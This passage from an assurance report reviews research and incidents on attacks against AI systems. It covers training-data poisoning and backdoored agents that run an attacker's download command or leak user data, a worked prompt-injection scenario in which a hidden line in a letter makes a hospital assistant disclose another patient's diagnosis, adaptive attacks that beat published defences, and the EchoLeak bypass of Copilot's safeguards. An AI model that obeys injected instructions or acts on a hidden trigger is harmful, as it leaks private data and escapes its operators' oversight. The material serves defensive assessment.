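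Some newer defences seemed to be exceptions, protecting privacy without making models easier to fool. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, suspected that the privacy tests were too weak. They changed the attack's objective and raised its step size tenfold, without changing the models. On one set of face photographs, this increased leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. For a defence called NegLS, a separate face-recognition program matched 10.5% of reconstructions to the right person under the original attack and 69.2% under the modified one.

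The results also depended on which program judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, the usual program recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained program recognised 90.1% of the same images.

With the better attack and the second program, Torp and colleagues' original formula explained much more of the variation across the wider set of models. Its measure of fit was 0.74 instead of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect, so the link is fairly strong but not exact. The experiments gave attackers full access to face-recognition models and plenty of similar photographs, so the results may not carry over to X-rays. Still, if a company reports high robustness and very low leakage without a mathematical guarantee, the assessor should check whether anybody adapted the privacy attack to the defence.

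### A joint test

If one team tests the hospital's classifier for evasion and another tests it for privacy, both can get reassuring results from a bad classifier. Private training may mask gradients and so mislead the evasion team, while the privacy team may miss a leak caused by adversarial training if it uses only unaltered scans. In Song and colleagues' experiment on photographs of clothing, the usual membership test scored only slightly higher on the PGD-trained model (58.32%) than on the ordinary one (57.12%). A test using altered images scored 64.49% on the PGD-trained model.

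The teams may also test different versions, for example if the company adds adversarial training after the privacy team has finished.

A better test would train four versions of the classifier on the same data: one ordinary, one with adversarial training, one with private training and one with both. For each version, the testers would decide by coin flip which of a set of similar scans to include in the training data, and would repeat the training several times to allow for chance. They would then run the same adaptive evasion attacks and membership tests on every version, including transferred attacks and membership tests with altered scans. The results might look like these invented figures.

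| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | True positives at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training | 88% | 47% | 8.0% |
| Private training | 85% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Both | 76% | 30% | 0.5% |

Here adversarial training quadruples the leak in the ordinary classifier but adds only 0.2 points to it in the private one. Private training lowers accuracy under attack by 17 points. Given these trade-offs, the hospital might reasonably decide that 76% ordinary accuracy is too low to accept in exchange for protection against both threats. It could then choose the private version and protect the image archive against tampering by other means.

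The test would answer the question only for that data, that type of classifier and those attacks. It is also expensive, but a company that cannot afford four versions can at least have both teams test the version it is about to release, and give the privacy team the evasion team's altered scans.

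## Experiments with poisoned data and injected instructions

An attacker has to alter a scan to fool the X-ray classifier. The assistant can be easier to attack, because anyone who writes text it reads, during training or in use, has a chance to change what it does.

### How many documents plant a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Earlier experiments on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share. If an attack required a fixed share, large models would be fairly safe, because they train on so much text. An attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to make up 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion.

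The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were generally trained on more text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model with a working backdoor produces normal text until the trigger appears, and then produces gibberish.

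The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. These results only suggest what might happen with an X-ray classifier, but they give an assessor reason to ask how many labels the contractor with a grudge could change, as well as what percentage.

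The pretraining result has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest models in use have far more than 13 billion parameters. The experiment also stopped after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Providers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant, which could weaken a backdoor. In a smaller test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

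### Whether the poison arrives and survives

A poisoned document has to reach the training set before it can do anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their text into saved copies, which they then put through the usual extraction and filtering steps. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. The overall chance for a page picked at random is

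$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, and every page accepted the post, about 6,300 would be enough. Automated posting makes either number possible.

Graf and colleagues poisoned training data to make models favour one company over a competitor. Later training on clean data removed much of this bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

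In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The table shows how often the finished agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts.

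| Model size | Trigger: a company's name in a file path | Trigger: a rare string planted in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because it can appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and without a trigger the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

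This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but probably not enough for an attacker to take reliable control of a hospital's computer.

Later training can also remove a backdoor completely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the same type of training lowered the success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%. If a provider claims that its own clean training would have removed any poison, an assessor should ask for a test.

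### What an assessor can check

Records are the easiest place for an assessor to start. The company should be able to list the sources of its training data, when it collected them and who could have edited them. If it started from a model that anyone can download, the assessor can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's. A match shows that nobody changed the file after publication, but the publisher may have trained the model on poisoned text without knowing it.

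Filtering the data helps less than one might expect. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000. Hu and colleagues' documents would also be hard to filter out because they read like normal prose.

The assessor can also search the finished model for a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact one. Microsoft reports good results and few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion parameters. But the scanner needs the model's files, so a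 hospital that can only send messages to the company's server can't use it. It also works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind this scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Triggers based on a topic or tone may therefore be much harder to find than fixed phrases.

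The largest of these tests is Hughes, Xing and colleagues' *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models. It assumes that the assessor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger, but they did find other phrases that made the model misbehave, which an assessor could easily mistake for a planted trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. A real assessor would have to guess it, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ possible three-token phrases.

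False alarms are a problem too:

- In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an auditor read samples of a model's output and judged whether it had a hidden policy. The auditor said yes in all ten runs on a backdoored model, and in nine of ten on a clean one. Asking which trigger the model had was more informative.
- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a model's parameters with those of clean models. The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a different speed. A correction removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoored model in that test.
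- *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs no access to parameters. It feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, and found triggers in 2.16% of rounds. The false-alarm rate was only 0.17% per round, but if rounds were independent, 100 of them would give a clean model about a 16% chance of a false alarm.

A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate, ideally by testing whether the suspected trigger causes the harmful behaviour. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, and no evidence against the undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have proved possible.

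Watching what the assistant does may make a backdoor easier to catch. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored agents used their tools to send users' data to an attacker when certain words appeared together. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. But two-word triggers also went off by mistake on 0.2% to 0.3% of ordinary queries. An assessor could miss these mistakes by reading only the replies, but has a good chance of seeing them by logging every outgoing request.

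### Why prompt injection differs from evasion

An attacker can also poison the material an assistant looks up, without interfering with its training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment on three agents, one of them for healthcare, in which attacks that poisoned less than 0.1% of an agent's memory or reference documents succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Clearing the poisoned memory or documents removes the attack, because the model hasn't changed. If the planted text is an instruction, the attack is a form of prompt injection.

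An evasion attack makes a classifier give a scan the wrong label, whereas prompt injection can succeed even when the model interprets the text correctly, if it follows instructions from someone with no authority to give them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input. The same words, "Include the latest blood results", are a proper request in the hospital's instructions but an attack in a forged letter.

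Tests of prompt injection therefore also have no equivalent of the size limit $r$. An attacker can write anything that fits in the letter, so a tester can't measure how far a message is from a harmless one and prove that the assistant is safe up to that distance.

#### From a forged letter to a leaked record

Suppose a man and his former wife are patients at the same hospital, and he wants to know her diagnosis. The hospital's assistant has a search tool that can open any patient's record.

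1. The man asks about his prescription and attaches a letter that seems to come from another clinic. A line in white type on a white background asks for his former wife's latest results.
2. The hospital's software extracts the letter's text, which loses the colour, and adds it to the hospital's instructions and the man's message.
3. The model treats the hidden line as part of its task and searches for her name.
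4. The search tool checks that the assistant has permission to open the record, which it does, and returns it.
5. The model drafts a helpful reply about the prescription and includes her diagnosis.
6. A nurse with forty other drafts to approve sends it.

Security fails at step 3, when an outsider changes what the assistant does. Confidentiality fails by step 6, when the patient's diagnosis reaches someone with no right to it. That also violates her privacy, and the hospital has very likely breached data-protection law.

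The security team's logs would show only an authorised account making a permitted search, and the privacy team's tests for memorised records would find nothing.

### What the attack tests measured

In CAISI's tests, the result depended heavily on the attacker. In January 2025, it reported on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and doing simulated office work. The strongest known attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used a random sample of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. Both figures are for one attempt per scenario. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the hospital's system.

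CAISI also repeated attacks aimed at five harmful actions 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

#### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. For breaches of confidentiality, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%, so a hospital that tests only what patients type could miss the larger risk from the files they attach. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, the success rate came close to 100% for most models within ten queries.

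*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers know. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't follow up on the agent's answer.

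The 0.5% success rate is low partly because it counts every failed experiment by every participant. By the end, participants had successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. For a hospital protecting one particular assistant, the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeded may be more useful than the share of attempts that succeeded.

Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An assessor can therefore test a weak model effectively with attacks that worked on a strong one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the differences between models can help people choose one, and that these differences didn't consistently match the models' capabilities.

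#### Twelve defences and an attacker who knows about them

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules. The original evaluations had usually used a fixed list of attacks, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, as researchers had long done for image classifiers, and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

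| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

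Fixed attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Against the filters, the automated attack could see the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try, which a patient writing to the hospital could not. But people in a competition with more than 500 participants also got past every defence they faced, even with limited feedback.

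The rates in this table aren't comparable with those from the public competitions. The table covers attacks found after a long search for something that works, while the competition rates also count the attempts made during the search.

#### Developers' own figures

Some developers publish the success rates of injection attacks in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A model's injection rate is therefore of little use unless the setting, number of attempts and safeguards match the hospital's.

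Some cards are harder to use. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. That ranking helps a buyer compare models, but it doesn't show how often attacks still succeed.

### What 300 failed attacks show

A tester who has seen 300 hostile messages fail can put the success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided that each message has the same chance $p$ of working, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success is then $(1-p)^{300}$, and the limit is the highest rate at which that chance is still at least 5%:

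$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63$$

To get this below 5% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 5,840 attempts without a single success.

The competition results suggest this worry is realistic. At Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate, a tester who made 300 independent attempts would have a 22% chance of never succeeding, and might approve a model that people had successfully attacked in 13 scenarios.

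Real attack attempts are rarely independent. Against Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. Assuming independence can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because attackers learn from their failures.

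Neither the 1% nor the 63% applies to an attacker with better messages. If CAISI had repeated its strongest known attack thousands of times, it would only have measured the 11% more precisely. It found the 81% by using new attacks. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore spend much of it on skilled people who know how the defence works.

### Training and filters, or limits on what the assistant can do

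Training a model to ignore injected instructions and filtering what it reads both make attacks less likely to succeed. Both are fairly easy to add, and they stop unsophisticated attackers. But the evidence that they work consists of attack trials, which the hospital has to repeat whenever the company updates the model or someone invents a better attack.

Filters also stop genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues found that filters had higher false-positive rates than the other defences, and that many successful injections looked too ordinary to block without raising those rates further. If a filter wrongly stopped 2% of the hospital's 1,000 daily messages, 20 patients a day would wait for somebody to read theirs, and some might be seriously ill.

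The alternative is to limit what the model can read or do, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. In the example of the forged letter, a search tool that opens only the writer's record would stop the attack at step 4, whatever the letter said. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an experiment that compared the two approaches on agents exposed to a self-spreading injection. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Running the agents in a temporary, isolated environment reduced it to zero in the cases tested.

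Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions, though their competition didn't measure how well these designs work. The table shows what each approach might mean for the hospital.

| Measure | Evidence an assessor can gather | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist injection | Adaptive attack trials on the current version | The assistant may ignore some genuine requests |
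| Filter incoming text | Adaptive attack trials and the false-alarm rate | Genuine messages wait for a person |
| Let the search tool open only the writer's record | The tool's code, its permissions and attempts to open other records | A mother can't ask about her child's appointment |
| Read attachments with a separate model that has no tools and returns only fixed fields, such as a medicine and a dose | The design, and tests of what can pass between the two models | The assistant loses anything that doesn't fit a field |
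| Have a nurse approve every reply | The share of deliberately planted errors that nurses catch | At 30 seconds each, 1,000 replies take more than eight hours |

The hospital can recover some of the lost usefulness, for instance by keeping a list of parents who may see their children's records. But every exception gives an attacker another route, and the assessor must also check the list.

Limits on access don't stop every attack. If a patient unknowingly attaches a doctored letter, the instructions in it could make the assistant send her own record to a stranger. To prevent this, the hospital would also have to fix the address that replies go to. A separate model that returns only a medicine and a dose can still return the wrong dose if the letter is false.

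An assessor can test such limits without devising clever attack messages. The hospital replaces the language model with a short program that tries every forbidden action, such as opening another patient's record or sending a reply to an unknown address. If the surrounding software blocks all of these actions, it should also block them when the real model attempts them, whether because of an injected instruction or an undiscovered backdoor. The result remains valid after the company updates the model, as long as the tools and permissions stay the same.

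## What incidents and enforcement cases show

Incidents show which attacks people chose to carry out against systems as their owners had configured them, and how much harm resulted, while laboratory tests show what an attacker could do. For example, a tested assistant usually has the permissions its documentation lists, but the one in use may still have access that somebody granted for a trial and forgot to remove.

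Counts of incidents are misleading, though, because they include only the cases that somebody detects and discloses. If attackers succeed $N$ times, victims notice a share $d$ of the attacks, and they disclose a share $r$ of those they notice, the public record contains about

$$N\times d\times r$$

cases. Suppose there are ten large thefts, and victims notice all of them and disclose 90%. There are also 1,000 quiet leaks through prompt injection, of which victims notice 2% and disclose a tenth. The record then shows nine thefts and two leaks, although leaks were a hundred times as common.

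The ShadowLeak demonstration shows how $d$ can come close to zero. Researchers hid instructions in an email and got ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they had connected to a Gmail account, to send inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The tool sent the data from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and device logs might contain no trace of it. If the hospital had a 5% chance of noticing each such attack and suffered ten, it would have a 60% chance of noticing none. An assessor who sees an empty incident log should first check what the log can record.

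### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read the emails and files its user can open. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a way for an outsider to steal data through it by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions hidden in it, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software would then request that address automatically, sending the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

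Microsoft had three safeguards in the way.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It missed one way of writing a link |
| A browser rule that blocks images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch the outside address itself |

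Aim Security's researchers found a way past each safeguard, and after that the whole attack chain worked. Multiplying failure rates is a poor way to estimate the risk from an attacker who can work on the safeguards one at a time. If three safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, that calculation would put the share of attacks getting through at only one in 1,000.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and knows of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral still call it the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system, which is true only in the sense that the attack worked on a real product. The case is good evidence about real configurations but doesn't show what criminals do. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National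 Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

An audit might have caught the flaw, depending on how the assessor tested for it. Prompt injection is at the top of OWASP's list, so an assessor who followed the list would have tested for it. But if they had sent a fixed set of well-known hostile messages, Microsoft's classifier would probably have blocked them, and Copilot would have passed. They would have had a better chance of finding the flaw if they had replaced the language model with a program that tries every forbidden action, which could have tried to send data out through every kind of link and every approved service.

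### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, dated 30 October, suggested that the attackers had got into an engineer's laptop, reached an internal service from there and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance had found no sign that anyone had stolen the keys to its wallets.

Four days later, Binance described a months-long campaign. A tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's own internal AI tools had helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists the same three elements. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials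 linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). It promised to cover all losses, so the harm fell mainly on the company.

The fake interview and the tampered download are ordinary attacks on people and software, but Binance's AI tools make the case relevant to AI assurance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert says these tools became part of the attack. If Binance is right that the tools helped the attackers reach the engineers' devices, the safeguard that failed was probably the limit on what an internal tool could access. OWASP lists this risk as excessive agency. An assessor might have found the route by trying to reach the wallet engineers' devices through the AI tools, but tests for evasion, membership inference or backdoors would almost certainly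 have missed it.

The download is the supply-chain part of the case. A fingerprint check might have exposed the tampering, unless the attackers controlled the publisher's copy.

These details come from the victim, which has an interest in making its attackers look sophisticated. The explanation also changed within days. An incident database entry based on the first version would have recorded a hacked laptop and omitted AI.

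### Web pages that confused a phishing detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) studied evasion in a working product, using data a security company supplied from its deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

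The detector failed on these pages, but the manual review behind it worked, so the main known harm is the time experts lost. Testing the detector with tiny changes to familiar pages would probably not have revealed the weakness. The draft standard prEN 18282 defines evasion broadly enough to cover this kind of failure, so an assessor could have found it by testing old evasion tricks and unfamiliar types of page.

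The sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, which limits any conclusion about attackers' methods. A page that fooled the detector completely would have passed as harmless and never reached the experts. Gradient methods can produce such pages, so the study was poorly suited to detecting their use.

### A public case of poisoning

The best-known case of poisoning is Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with the public. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day, as CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* recounts. Asking who could add to Tay's training data would have exposed the problem before launch, because any member of the public could.

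People noticed Tay's bad behaviour quickly because it was public and constant. Incident collections therefore probably overrepresent cases like Tay relative to backdoors.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry into ChatGPT after press reports of a technical bug on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then suspended the ban in April in return for changes. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

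The table lists the Garante's charges, with the kind of evidence that could settle each one.

| Charge | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | Whether the Garante received a notification |
| OpenAI could not show that it had identified a lawful basis before training its models | Dated documents |
| Its privacy policy told people too little | The text of the policy |
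| It had no system for checking users' ages | The sign-up process |
| It did not carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023 | Records of the campaign |

None of this requires a technical test of the model, and the case history in the Tribunale di Roma (2026) judgment doesn't include one. The Garante worked from press reports, two requests for information, OpenAI's answers and written defence, and a hearing.

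The court annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with its only EU establishment in one member state normally answers to that state's authority for processing that affects several countries. The Garante started its formal proceedings against OpenAI in January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court held that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

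The court therefore didn't need to consider the other nine grounds of appeal. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes an article by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Neither the ruling nor the annulled decision therefore proves whether training on personal data is lawful.

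#### Other cases

The fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Days before the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality. An assessor who records only "fine annulled" for both companies would miss the difference between the two rulings.

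Authorities have achieved more by other means than by fines. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In June 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, de-identified data and output filters. In August 2024 the same authority asked Ireland's High Court to stop X using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

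Complaints can also start an inquiry. Garante Privacy (2026) describes how reports of deepfakes prompted an investigation, followed by a warning to users of services that can imitate people's faces and voices.

As the Cross-Border Data Forum and the Garante describe them, none of these cases depended on testing what a model had memorised. If the hospital faced a similar inquiry, a dated record of its lawful basis would probably help it more than a good result on a membership inference test. Test results could matter more in a case about whether a model is anonymous, because the EDPB expects regulators to look at attack tests when they assess anonymity.

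### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In December 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers use simple tactics against AI systems, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms. They studied phishing pages and searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no incident in the database caused by adversarial examples.

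Their explanation is that an attacker will choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources, and computing gradients requires expertise and either access to the model or a good substitute for it. Deployed systems add obstacles. Facebook's spam filter, for example, had several layers that mixed machine learning with other techniques, and it didn't respond instantly, so a spammer couldn't easily tell which change had worked.

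Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. A criminal who is paying for people's time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

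Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by admitting, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers have repeated their claim more often than they have tested it. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it takes this from earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

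The absence of evidence for calculated attacks also proves less than it seems to, because someone who finds a misclassified file or web page usually can't tell whether the attacker calculated the change or guessed it.

Gradient tests would still be useful if the claim were entirely true. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a malware detector in real use. It notes that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep the best ones. Gradients mainly make this search faster, so a detector that withstands a well-run gradient attack will usually withstand random trial and error within the same limits. Neither test covers attackers who ignore those limits, as the people behind the phishing pages did.

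### What the incident collections contain

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, with case studies. It contained 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and CyberDefenders counts 57 in the May 2026 release. Some of this 70% growth must come from better collection rather than more attacks. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and made it easier to submit cases.

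Many of the cases in ATLAS aren't crimes. CyberDefenders calls them real attacks on real systems, but its opening example is a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's staff. They queried an internal model until they could build a copy, found inputs that fooled the copy, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have denied. This is a transfer attack much like those in the laboratory. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) says that ATLAS draws on both real cases and demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which re-examined cases mostly from ATLAS, has a category for attacks that academics staged without malice.

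Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique by the evidence for it:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

An assessor who wants to know what attackers do should look at the last group. A technique gets the label after a single criminal use, so the label doesn't show how common the technique is.

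*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies seven cases from the AI Incident Database, five as traditional attacks and two as adversarial attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model. The two adversarial cases do not necessarily contradict Apruzzese and colleagues, because the classification describes what the attacker knew and could also apply to a researcher's demonstration. Seven cases are too few to estimate what proportion of attacks are adversarial.

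Collections are also slow to cover new kinds of system. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks and for gaps in its coverage of agents. MITRE has started to fill these gaps. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) describes MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. MITRE looked for techniques that many attacks depend on, since blocking one of them could stop several attacks.

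Criminal incidents fit the claim about gradients fairly well, though no collection of incidents was designed to test it. EchoLeak required carefully worded English, and the Binance attackers used a fake job interview. This gives the hospital a reason to test simple attacks first, such as a forged referral letter or a stolen staff password.

The argument from cost may not hold for long, however. It dates from 2022, when an expert had to spend time adapting a gradient attack to a new defence. AI agents have since broken some published defences for a few dollars each, and attackers can download many of the models on which products are built. If calculating a change to an input becomes cheaper than guessing one, attackers will have good reason to switch to gradient attacks.

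## What pilots and surveys of assurance practice show

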